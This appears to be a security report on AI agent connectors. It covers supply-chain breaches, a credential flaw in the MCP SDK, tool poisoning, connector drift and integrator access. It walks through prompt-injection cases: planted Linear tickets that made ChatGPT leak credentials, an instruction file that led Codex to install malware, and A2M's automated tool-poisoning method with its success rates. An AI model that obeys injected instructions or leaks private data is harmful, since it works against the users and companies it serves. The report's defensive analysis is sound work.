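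LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with stronger checks after March, but attackers got through again in October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the October attack to a key that an employee accidentally published in May. The key gave access to the platform on which LiteLLM runs its own AI agents. The company quickly noticed and removed the file containing the key, but never cancelled the key itself. On October 10 an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions.

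From there the attacker stole tokens from two engineers who could publish releases. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. The week of the malicious October 21 release, it had relaxed that rule to get fixes out faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

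PyPI quarantined this version after about an hour and 45 minutes. The attacker had also published a malicious copy of the ready-to-run package, including under the "latest" label, and that copy stayed up for about two and a half hours. Customers who were safe in March because they used that package could therefore have been exposed in October if they downloaded the latest version.

### A flaw in the official Python SDK

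An attacker doesn't always need to run code on the victim's machine. In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK disclosed a flaw that could let a malicious remote server steal credentials from a legitimate application. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains how the attack works.

The flaw is in the first step of the OAuth sequence, where the connector specifies which authorization server the application should use. The affected versions of the SDK did not always check this information. A hostile connector could provide login details that listed the user's real login service but gave the attacker's address for the final exchange. The application would then send the attacker the short code from the user's sign-in, a one-time proof meant to make a stolen code useless, and the client secret, which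 is a long-lived password that identifies the application. The attacker could present all three to the real service and receive a valid token with every permission that the application had.

Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test. A person signing in saw the genuine page, so even a suspicious user would have seen nothing wrong. Some applications log in automatically, and attacking those required no user action. The maintainers rated the automatic case 7.5 out of 10 for severity and the interactive one 6.5.

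Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, but applications that log in automatically remain exposed until the developer also names the login service they should trust. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so a company could install the update, record the flaw as closed and still be vulnerable. If an attacker has already taken the client secret, it works until someone changes it.

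The four forms of attack differ mainly in what the attacker controls, and some incidents fit more than one:

| Incident | What the attacker controlled | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fake exchange helpers | The whole connector | When the agent started it |
| Claude Code extension | The marketplace's stored copy | When the editor started |
| LiteLLM, March | Publishing credentials | When Python started, for version 1.82.8 |
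| LiteLLM, October | Engineers' tokens and the release process | After installation of the bad release |
| Python SDK flaw | A remote server | During login |

### Counting bad connectors

It would be useful to know what share of connectors is dangerous, but the available counts measure different things.

The security company OX examined 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers from five registries. Its research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, gives the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX contributed to The Hacker News as a partner. Many listings shared an internet address, so the team reduced them to 5,095 unique hostnames and checked where each one led. Of these, 15.6% (about 795) were outside the United States, 2.3% (about 117) no longer led anywhere, and 0.45% (about 23) ran through services that people use to make a program on their own computer reachable online.

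None of these figures counts malicious code. Hosting abroad matters to an American company with rules about where its data may go, but a German company might consider a server in Germany the safer choice. The dead addresses are a better sign of danger. Anyone could take over six of them by registering an expired domain for $4 to $12 a year, and would then receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old connector. Those six are only about 0.1% of the 5,095 hostnames.

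OX also points out that a remote server can run different code from the code in its public repository, so reading the repository doesn't necessarily reveal what the server does. This limitation applies to every survey of this kind. Counting hostnames also misses local connectors, such as the fake ones Apiiro described.

Other researchers start with known malware and look for more of it. Apiiro found 36 repositories in one operation. Island, a security company, confirmed roughly 7,600 malicious repositories in a long-running campaign whose operators had recently begun to disguise malware as skills and MCP servers. These counts show the size of a campaign, but they can't be used to calculate what share of a registry's connectors are malicious, because most of the repositories were never connectors and many were never in a registry.

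"Vulnerable" is equally ambiguous. In *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, Zorz (2026) applies the term to abandoned MCP servers with serious flaws that nobody will fix. The servers' developers meant no harm, and a flaw does damage only if an attacker can reach it. A survey that counts abandoned servers along with deliberate malware will report a much higher rate of "unsafe" connectors than one that counts only malware.

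Skills are even harder to classify because much of a skill is ordinary prose. Suppose three scanners check the same 1,000 skills. The first compares scripts with known malware and flags 10. The second flags every instruction to download and run something, which gives 150. The third uses a language model to judge whether each skill does more than its description states, and flags 60. If five skills are on all three lists and the lists don't otherwise overlap, the share of "malicious" skills is 0.5% when counting only those flagged by all three scanners and 21% when counting those flagged by any. The results can differ this much even if every scanner works as designed. Plenty of legitimate skills include instructions to install something, and a malicious skill with no script would pass the first scanner. A headline rate is therefore hard to interpret without the scanner's definition of "malicious"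 and a manually checked sample.

### What is different from ordinary package attacks

Attackers have published lookalike packages and stolen maintainers' accounts for years, and most of what they did in these cases was familiar. The malware in the fake exchange helpers looked for wallets and browser passwords. LiteLLM's attackers wanted cloud keys, as they would have from any popular library. A company that already controls which packages its developers install has much of the defense it needs against these attacks.

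One difference is that hostile code inside a connector can already reach live credentials, as in the Klue breach. The difference is smaller for developers, whose machines have always been full of credentials, but connectors spread the same exposure to office staff who would never have installed a software package before. Attackers also seem interested in agents' settings. In May 2026 they published a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor extension with more than 2.2 million installs, and VentureBeat reports that it specifically targeted Claude Code's configuration files. Nx Console's developers removed that version within 11 minutes. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes malware that stole developers' secrets and turned up in September in a genuine memory plugin for the agent OpenClaw.

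The break-ins at Cursor and LiteLLM are probably better evidence. The Cursor attacker got further in with credentials that agents had left in old session records, and the LiteLLM attacker did so with credentials that agents held on the agent platform. An agent that handles passwords leaves copies in its records, and an agent that works without supervision needs a token that is always available. Ordinary care could have prevented both incidents, but using agents gave the companies more places to secure.

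The second difference is that a skill works partly through plain-language instructions. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises a case that the company Forever Security described in October, in which an instruction file found in a Downloads folder was written to get OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package. The file was formatted text. A conventional malware scanner looks for harmful code, which in this case was in a package the agent had not yet downloaded. Whether such an instruction works also depends on the agent's model, so the same skill could be harmless with one agent and dangerous with another.

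Agents have also started to choose software themselves. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up malicious repositories without being given a link. Fake stars and busy-looking projects may therefore mislead agents as well as people, and an agent with permission to install what it finds could go straight from the search to step 1. Zorz reports that, even with no attacker involved, coding agents install abandoned MCP servers because those servers appear in their training data. Training data doesn't include later changes, such as a connector's developers abandoning it or someone else taking it over, so an agent would have to check a current list before installing anything.

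## Connectors that influence what the agent does

Misleading text has no effect until a model reads it and acts on it, unlike stolen tokens and hostile code. An attacker who relies on text only has to get it into something the agent reads, and doesn't need a password or a program on the victim's machine.

Security researchers call an agent that falls for this a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a company's backup program can write to any file on a server. An employee who has no access to the payroll file tells the program to save its log under that file's name. The program overwrites the payroll file without checking whether the employee has permission to change it.

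An agent is in a similar position. In the contract example, the agent can read and send the employee's mail. A stranger can't, but they can email the employee, and if the agent treats a line in that email as an instruction, it will use the employee's access for the stranger's purposes. Programmers can fix the backup program by making it check the requester's permissions. A similar fix is much harder for an agent, because the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the inbox all reach the model as text in one input. Applications label these parts, but the model relies on its training to treat them differently, and it sometimes fails to.

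Some confused deputy attacks don't rely on language. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome that the firm Manifold Security demonstrated in July 2026. Any other extension in the user's browser could fake the click that starts certain built-in tasks, and so make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome didn't check that a person had clicked. Adding that check is a routine fix, but nobody has an equally simple check for malicious instructions in an email.

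### Where the hostile text comes from

A connector's author can put hostile instructions in a tool's description, which can affect the agent even if it never calls that tool. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a "Fact of the Day" tool could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history. The agent could already reach the messages through another connector. A hostile description can also imitate a legitimate tool's description, so that the agent calls the wrong tool.

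The author can instead keep the description harmless and put the instructions in the data the tool returns. Someone who read the description before approving the connector would find nothing wrong, and the connector might work normally for months before it began adding instructions. The term "tool poisoning" covers both methods.

The third possibility is a legitimate connector that carries a stranger's text, such as the contract with a planted instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

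| Where the text is | Who writes it | Would a review of the connector find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The connector's author | Often, if someone reads the description |
| Data from a hostile connector | The connector's author | Only by watching what it returns |
| Data from an honest connector | Anyone who can send an email or file a ticket | No, because the connector works as it should |

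The last row is the biggest problem for a company that relies on vetting its vendors. Even if it chose an excellent mail connector from a reputable firm, anyone who can send email could still put text in front of the agent.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

To steal data with text alone, an attacker needs an agent that has private data, text from outside, and a way to send data out, all at the same time. If the agent has no private data or no way to send it out, an attacker could still do other damage, such as getting the agent to delete files.

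The three often come from different connectors. Acharya and Gupta give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Separate reviewers would correctly find that the file connector sends nothing and that the mail connector can't open files, but an agent with both tools can email the files to anyone. Gaire and colleagues describe a related problem, in which text that an agent was only supposed to read leads it to take write actions elsewhere.

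The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of connectors. Suppose a company has approved 10 connectors after reviewing each one separately. Of these, 6 bring in outside text and 5 can write or send. Any of the 6 could supply an instruction that the agent carries out through any of the 5, so there are up to 6 × 5 = 30 source-to-action pairs, which the company's 10 reviews did not cover.

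Many of the 30 pairs will be harmless in practice. But since 6 and 5 add up to more than 10, at least one connector must be on both lists. A mail connector usually is, and because it also holds private messages, it can supply all three ingredients by itself. Approving an eleventh connector that both brings in text and sends it out would add 12 pairs, raising the count to 7 × 6 = 42.

Tools that can act have probably become more common. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of 177,436 MCP tools in which the share that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The study covers tools that developers published, not the ones companies use, so it's only a rough guide to what a typical agent can do.

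Logging and search tools can also leak private data, though they are easy to overlook. Acharya and Gupta describe an attack that gets the agent to "log" private data somewhere the attacker can read it.

### The 2025 deep research leak

*How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated how connectors can influence what an agent does. It used ChatGPT's deep research feature, whose agent often works for more than ten minutes without supervision. At the time, OpenAI accepted a custom connector for this feature only if it offered exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". This was a sensible precaution because neither tool can change or delete anything.

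The researcher built a connector called Remote Matrix that followed the rule, and connected it alongside Linear, a service software teams use to track their work. The researcher then gave the agent a harmless task, which was to compile a table of all open issues. To make a leak more likely, the researcher planted instructions in some Linear tickets and in the description of a Remote Matrix tool. One instruction told the agent to write like a caveman, which made it easy to see whether the agent was obeying.

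ChatGPT started sending search queries to Remote Matrix in caveman language. The queries also contained sensitive information from the Linear tickets, and one combined details of a live service with login credentials that had been in separate tickets. An old test injection the researcher had left in another ticket apparently made the agent look for a Slack tool so it could post a message.

A search query sends data to whoever runs the search, so Remote Matrix can send data out even though a company would have listed it as read-only in the earlier count. If any of the 10 connectors might have a hostile operator, all 10 could send data out, and the number of pairs rises to 60. That count is too pessimistic for a company that has chosen its vendors carefully, but it's about right for someone who installs connectors from GitHub.

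Vendors have since added defences that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic now runs probes in many of its products that inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, a separate classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has changed how it thinks about the problem. In March, OpenAI compared prompt injection to the social engineering of human employees, which a company can't stop just by filtering their mail. It also acknowledged that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before triggering countermeasures, though this is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts it counted as sophisticated.

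These defences should catch many attacks like the one on Linear, but they don't isolate the connectors from each other, so the same agent can still read from one service and write to another.

### The A2M study

The caveman test used instructions one person wrote by hand. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. The attacker publishes a malicious tool and controls its name, its description and the data it returns. The attacker can't see the victim's model weights, hidden instructions or memory, but can run a similar agent privately and study how it responds.

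The attack, whose name stands for "Attraction-to-Manipulation", has two stages because the malicious tool has two jobs:

1. One language model writes many names and descriptions for the tool, and the attacker keeps the ones that most often get the test agent to call it.
2. The attacker then works on the returned data. A model reads the record of each failed attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and suggests a revision, and another model rewrites the tool.

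Li and colleagues tested this on 95 everyday tasks, such as office work and travel planning, in an environment with 70 MCP servers and 527 tools. The tool was designed to steal an access key from the user's files, add an unauthorized server to the agent's settings, make the task fail, or run up the bill by keeping the agent busy. They developed the attacks against GLM-4.6, then tried them unchanged on four other models.

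| Model | Called the tool (key theft test) | Stole the key | Changed the settings | Made the task fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 95.1% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.1% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.6% | 18.9% | 23.7% | 48.8% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 40.5% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 64.9% | 0% | 0% | 22.0% |

The attack that ran up the bill raised costs to 32.4 times normal on GLM-4.6, but to an average of 2.7 times normal on the other four models.

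Getting an agent to call the malicious tool was much easier than making it do something harmful afterwards. GPT-5 called the tool in about two-thirds of the key theft tests and never gave up the key. This is encouraging, but nobody had tuned the attack against GPT-5. On GLM-4.6, where the attacker could practise, attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 24.5% on the other four models. Practising cost about $3 in computing for each task and attack goal.

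The study probably overstates the danger to a company that controls which connectors its staff can install. Li and colleagues gave the agent the malicious tool directly, among others relevant to the task, so the attacker didn't have to get it installed, which is the hard part. The attacker also tailored each tool to a particular task. When they tried the descriptions on similar tasks that the attacker hadn't seen, the five models still called the tool 74% to 90% of the time, but they didn't measure whether the attack then succeeded. All five models are also old by late 2026 standards.

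Most of the defences tested did little. A filter for unnatural-sounding text was useless because it flagged a larger share of harmless tools than of malicious ones. A small language model that audited the tools raised no false alarms, but it caught at most 32.5% of any kind of attack. Rewording every tool description before the agent saw it reduced the average rate of calls to the malicious tool from 80.7% to 72.5%.

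Information-flow control worked much better. This defence marks data from outside tools as untrusted and the contents of local files as confidential, then checks each later tool call against rules about how the agent may use such data. On GLM-4.6, it reduced key theft from 65.9% to 20.6% and task failure from 92.9% to 11.1%. The agent still called the malicious tool more than 80% of the time. The defence worked by limiting what the agent could do after reading the hostile text, and didn't require a better model.

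### How often injection works in late 2026

The best published results for current models are far lower than those in the A2M study. Anthropic's September 2026 card uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The attacks come from public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which people tried to hijack agents with text hidden in outside data. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked across several models and ran them in 37 scenarios.

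The choice of model greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. For the slightly older Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

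Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer through the screen. In the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to connectors, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. Anthropic ran the test without its defences against injection, so its products should do better.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. In late 2025, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 33.6% of the time after ten attempts and 63% of the time after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those figures come from an older benchmark, so they aren't strictly comparable with newer ones, but a different set of attacks is unlikely to explain all of the drop from 33.6% to Fable 5.1's 0.7%.

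Attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when the text came through tools and outside content (2.94% to 3.77%) than when it was typed directly into the chat (about 0.05%), according to OpenAI's August figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). These figures are not a sound basis for ranking GPT-5.6 against Claude. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what four developers disclosed about earlier models and found that they used different tests, with OpenAI relying on an internal one for connectors. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

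The 0.1% rate is not a reliable estimate of a real attacker's chance of success, because the rate depends heavily on the attacks used. Opus 5 originally scored 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. It scored 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios. Anthropic also notes that models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them, and it left out the models that competitors had targeted, so Fable 5.1's score mostly measures resistance to attacks developed against other models.

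The other reason is that real attackers don't have to stop at 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's result is based on five successes in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would succeed about 7% of the time with 100 attempts and about half the time with 1,000. The assumption is crude, because a thousand variations on a bad idea may all fail, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure. But unless the developer notices and closes the account, anyone can buy access to the same model and practise in private, as Li and colleagues did with GLM-4.6, so the victim might see only the attempt that works.

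### Better models or a different design?

The falling rates are strong evidence for the view that better models will close this path. The Decoder also reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. The 2026 results suggest that more capable models are not always easier to hijack, which was once a reasonable worry because they follow instructions better. Acharya and Gupta repeat that worry, citing a 72.8% success rate against OpenAI's o1-mini. But developers can evidently train a model to follow its user closely and ignore most of the instructions it finds in an email.

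The opposing view is that the design is at fault. An agent has to read outside text to be useful. Training can make mistakes rarer, but it can't give the kind of guarantee that a permission check gives for the backup program. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The A2M results offer some support to both sides. On the key theft test, adding information-flow control to GLM-4.6 cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds, while switching to GPT-5, a better model, cut it to zero. But the comparison is biased in favour of switching, because the attacker had practised against GLM-4.6 and not against GPT-5.

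The two views mostly answer different questions. Better models have already made mass-mailed injections much less likely to work, and will probably reduce their success rate further. But the critics of the design are right, at least for now, that a company can't rule out a leak if it connects a model to its most sensitive records and lets strangers write to the model. Companies manage the risk of employees falling for phishing emails by limiting what any one employee can do. Agents still need similar limits even if injections rarely work, especially when one success could expose a whole mailbox.

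In the deep research case, data could also leak without an injection. An agent that searches several sources may use what it finds in one to query another. The user switched on both connectors and asked for a thorough answer, so the agent would arguably be doing its job. Even a better model that resists injection wouldn't prevent this, because the company has to decide which data may go to which connector.

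## Connectors that change after approval

When a company reviews a connector, it sees only the connector as it was that day. Connector drift is any change in a connector's tools, permissions or instructions after the company approved it. Most drift is probably innocent, such as when a vendor adds a feature, rewrites a description that caused model errors, or drops a tool that nobody used.

A rug pull is deliberate drift that turns a trusted connector malicious. *ETDI* (2025), a proposed defence for MCP, describes a provider that offers a well-behaved tool, waits for users to approve it, then changes what it does or which data it accesses. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds a slower version in which each change looks harmless and only their combined effect is malicious. Reviewers could miss this if they compare each version with the previous one, and would do better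 to compare it with the version the company originally approved.

To anyone outside the vendor, a rug pull can look just like a useful new feature. If the mail connector in the contract example gains a tool that sets up automatic forwarding, the vendor may be responding to customer requests or preparing to copy everyone's mail.

Drift also differs from an ordinary software update, which replaces code on the customer's machine. An update usually has a version number, and the customer can delay it or compare the new copy with the old one. A remote connector can drift without a new version number or any chance for the customer to delay the change or compare copies. Many updates also cause no drift, because they fix a bug and leave the tools, permissions and instructions unchanged.

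### How a remote connector changes

A remote connector's tool list is whatever the vendor's server currently returns. For the mail connector, a change could go like this:

1. On Monday an administrator approves the connector, which has two tools, "search mail" and "send message".
2. On Tuesday the vendor adds "create forwarding rule" on its own server and rewrites the description of "send message".
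3. On Wednesday an employee opens the application, which connects to the server and fetches the new list.
4. The model can now call the forwarding tool with Monday's token, as long as the token's scope covers it.

The vendor can also change what "send message" does without editing the list, or move the service to other servers behind the same web address.

The Model Context Protocol lets a server announce that its list has changed, but the announcement goes to the application, not to a person. *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, includes a complaint that an application can ignore the announcement during a session. Since July 2026, the protocol has also let applications keep a copy of the list for as long as the server permits, so the vendor has some control over how soon a change reaches them.

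The companies that run connector directories could check changes on their customers' behalf, but their rules differ. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* describes an MCP server as "a live API" whose developer can change the tools with no resubmission and "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic says that under its current rules developers still don't resubmit, but a reviewer approves changes to the tool names shown on the directory page. Anthropic's directory policy also bans hidden instructions and promises "ongoing reviews", so there may be spot checks.

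OpenAI used to lock a published app's tool names and descriptions until the developer resubmitted the app for review, according to a rule quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI now has a looser system, described in its *Upload and submit your plugin*. OpenAI scans each connector daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until approved, and if OpenAI holds back a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old description.

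### What changed in six weeks

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* is the most detailed count of connector changes in these directories. The company tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them (37%) changed in some way. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it has an interest in making these changes look alarming. The study did not measure harm, and it reports no connector that turned malicious.

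Dropbox's connector changed in several ways at once:

| Dropbox connector | First day | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds instructions for the model | No | Yes |

"Destructive" means that a tool can delete or overwrite something. An administrator who approved the connector on the first day would have approved only a third of the tools it had six weeks later, and none of the destructive ones. Dropbox can legitimately want agents to manage files as well as read them, but a company might reasonably have accepted the first version of the connector and refused the second.

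Other well-known connectors grew too. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32, and Miro's went from one tool that could write to 15.

Connectors can now also change the instructions they give the model, through a ChatGPT field that lets them put text directly into its context, separate from their tool descriptions. No connector used the field in early May, and 283 did by the end of June. According to PromptArmor, most use it to help the agent work with their tools. One connector, Aleph, told the agent to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong or incomplete, and that feedback could include sensitive data the user was working on. This is probably an honest attempt to find bugs, but it would also send data out without the user asking.

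The study's rate of one change every nine minutes implies about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the categories PromptArmor lists add up to only about 3,900, so the rate must include other, perhaps smaller, changes. The 37% figure is based on a group of connectors that grew during the six weeks. The two directories had 1,442 connectors between them in early May, so many of the 2,517 must have been added later and had less time to change.

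### Which changes bring up a consent screen

A consent screen normally appears when an application asks for a permission outside the existing grant. Most of the changes in the study wouldn't require that:

| Change | Number | New consent screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools added | 1,686 | Only if a tool needs a new scope |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 | No |
| Tools that changed their inputs | 664 | No |
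| Connectors that began adding instructions | 283 | No |
| New scopes requested | 86 | Yes, before the connector can use them |
| Connectors that changed address | 50 | Perhaps, if the old token isn't valid there |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 | Only if the old grant didn't cover writing |

The 86 new scopes are only about 2% of the listed changes, and Slack (33), Brex (16) and Dropbox (8) added about two-thirds of them. Users of most of the 931 connectors that changed would therefore have had no new permission to approve.

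A consent screen may not help much even when it appears. Slack's connector went from one scope to 34, and few people will read 34 permissions before approving them. A service that runs its own connector also decides which scope each tool requires, so it could put a new "delete" tool under a broad scope that users have already granted.

### The Alexa precedent

Researchers found the same gap between review and later behaviour in Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Outside developers can write small voice applications for Alexa called "skills", which are different from the instruction packages that agents use. A skill's front end sets which phrases it recognises, and its back end, the developer's code, determines the response.

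In *Are you home alone?* (2020), researchers submitted an Alexa skill that offered to tell a joke and listened for "yes" or "no". After Amazon published it, they rewrote only the back end, which didn't trigger a second review. The skill could already recognise both answers, so it could now ask any yes-or-no question, including the one in the paper's title. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills that also identified back-end changes after approval as a weakness.

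*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) relays the proposal to recertify a skill whenever its developer changes either part, and accepts that this would slow certification. It also argues that companies such as Amazon need access to the back-end code. Recertification depends on that access, because reviewers can't assess changes they can't see.

Changes after approval matter more for agents than they did for Alexa. A changed voice skill mostly had to ask the user for information, whereas a connector may already hold a token for the user's mailbox when it changes. Its new descriptions can also affect how the agent uses other connectors.

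### Does one-time approval fail?

The argument against approving a connector only once is that the approval covers a description that later changes without anyone telling the customer. If this is true, an old approval is weak evidence of what the connector does today.

Approval can cover how a connector behaves as well as how it is described. OpenAI asks developers for a test account, five cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should not act, so its reviewers can see how the tools behave at the time of the review. The developer can still change that behavior later. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explains that even when OpenAI locked the approved tool list, calls still went to the developer's live server. A vendor could therefore leave the approved text unchanged and change what happens to the data. For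 example, it might start sending the data to another AI service. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of 487 Claude connectors already appear to send data to one.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of hidden change by recording how 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers responded to test requests, then repeating the requests over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though the researchers had fixed the servers' version numbers. The seven had not necessarily become dangerous, but checking the version or the description would have missed all of them.

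One proposed defence compares a tool's current responses with those recorded at approval. In a simulated rug pull, the malicious tool contaminated 15 of 16 agent tasks without the defence and 9 with it. The defence can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while secretly sending a copy of the data elsewhere, which is what a careful attacker would build.

Estimates of how often descriptions change depend heavily on what the researcher counts. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the entries never changed, while the most frequently changed 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. This is much lower than PromptArmor's 37%, but Bharti studied registry entries, whose descriptions are at most 100 characters long, not the tool lists that models read.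 *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that the latest versions of its servers had modified or deprecated 54.6% of the original tools.

Even at Bharti's lower rate, a company with ten connectors has about a 72% chance that at least one will change in a month, if each has an 11.9% chance of changing and the changes are independent. At PromptArmor's rate, about four of the ten would change in six weeks. A typical company may see more changes than this, because Slack, GitHub and Dropbox were among the connectors that changed most.

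*ETDI* and *MCP-38* claim that nobody is told about these changes, which was mostly right when they were written but is now too strong. OpenAI should notice a changed tool list through its daily scan, though the employee who uses the connector will often still not be told. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* also says that administrators can allow new actions, allow only those that read data, or disable them. A company that disables them would have kept Dropbox's 16 extra tools switched off until someone reviewed them. However, some apps don't offer this setting, and a rewritten description of an existing tool doesn't count as a new action.

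### Could anyone review all of it?

A common reply is that most drift is useful, and that reviewing every change would overwhelm reviewers and delay improvements. OpenAI's stricter system is good evidence for this. One developer in the forum thread on app updates waited about two weeks for a review when submissions surged. Another, in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, had waited almost two months to fix a small bug in an app's interface. Such queues delay security fixes as well as new features, so reviewing every change could leave customers less safe.

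The reply is much weaker for a single company, which has to follow only the connectors it uses. The changes PromptArmor lists come to about 1.6 per connector in six weeks, so a company with 30 connectors would have about 47 to review, or eight a week. Most would be reworded descriptions, changed inputs and harmless new tools. The company would have only about eight to review in the six weeks if it limited itself to new scopes, new addresses, new instructions for the model, read-only tools or connectors that gained write access, and new ChatGPT tools marked destructive. A company that uses the connectors that change most often would have more, since PromptArmor logged 122 changes for Slack alone, but it still seems that one person could manage the work.

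The company would need a way to detect the changes. Bharti recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the approved text and checking the text again whenever the fingerprint changes, with regular rechecks of everything else. For the whole registry, that meant rechecking about 39 of roughly 19,000 descriptions a day. The same method should catch most of the changes PromptArmor counted if it is applied to the live tool list, but it would miss a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. Customers can pin a connector, or fix it to one version, only when they control which version runs.

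Software could do some of the sorting, but scanners often flag different things as dangerous. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills for the agent OpenClaw, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. A clean result from one scanner is therefore a poor reason to approve a new tool that can delete files, but it is probably enough to approve a reworded description of a tool that only reads public data.

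## Consultants, contractors and outside evaluators

Even a company that checks every connector for changes can overlook the people who set up the connectors. These integrators need access to do their work, as do the outside firms that AI developers pay to evaluate a model before release.

Integrator access is the ability of an outside firm or its staff to enter, run or change an AI deployment, or to read the material behind it. A connector offers a fixed list of tools at any one time, but a person with an administrator account can do anything the account permits.

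### Forms of integrator access

| Form | Where a company would find it | Why it tends to outlast the job |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | The user directory, or the agent platform's settings | Nobody tells the person who closes accounts that the project has ended |
| Service credential | Cloud settings, or a file on a server | The agent may stop working if someone cancels it |
| Shared account | The user directory, as a single user | People who leave the integrator still know the password |
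| Test environment | The integrator's own systems | The integrator keeps it for the next round of tests |
| Client material | The integrator's file and code servers | Consultants keep old projects for reference |

A service credential is a key or password for a program rather than a person. One created by an integrator will often still work after the integrator's user account is deleted. A test environment is a separate copy of the agent or model, sometimes with real data or working tokens, and often with fewer safeguards than the live version. Client material includes network diagrams, settings files and notes, and it can be shared more widely than the client expects. McKinsey, for example, lists outside companies such as Snowflake and SAP as subprocessors and warns that it may use others for particular projects.

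A list of connectors records the services an agent can call, not the people who can change the agent, so it misses the access an integrator leaves behind. Suppose a company has approved ten connectors. After finishing the job, its integrator leaves two administrator accounts, three service credentials, one shared login that six people know, and a test copy of the agent with tokens for four of the connectors. The list still has ten entries, but it omits 2 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 10 working credentials. It doesn't show the four tokens because it names each connector once, however many copies of its token exist.

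The known cases had different causes. A person apparently misused access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attackers took over a store of client material at Red Hat, and Anthropic and its evaluator Irregular misunderstood which of them had closed off a test environment.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

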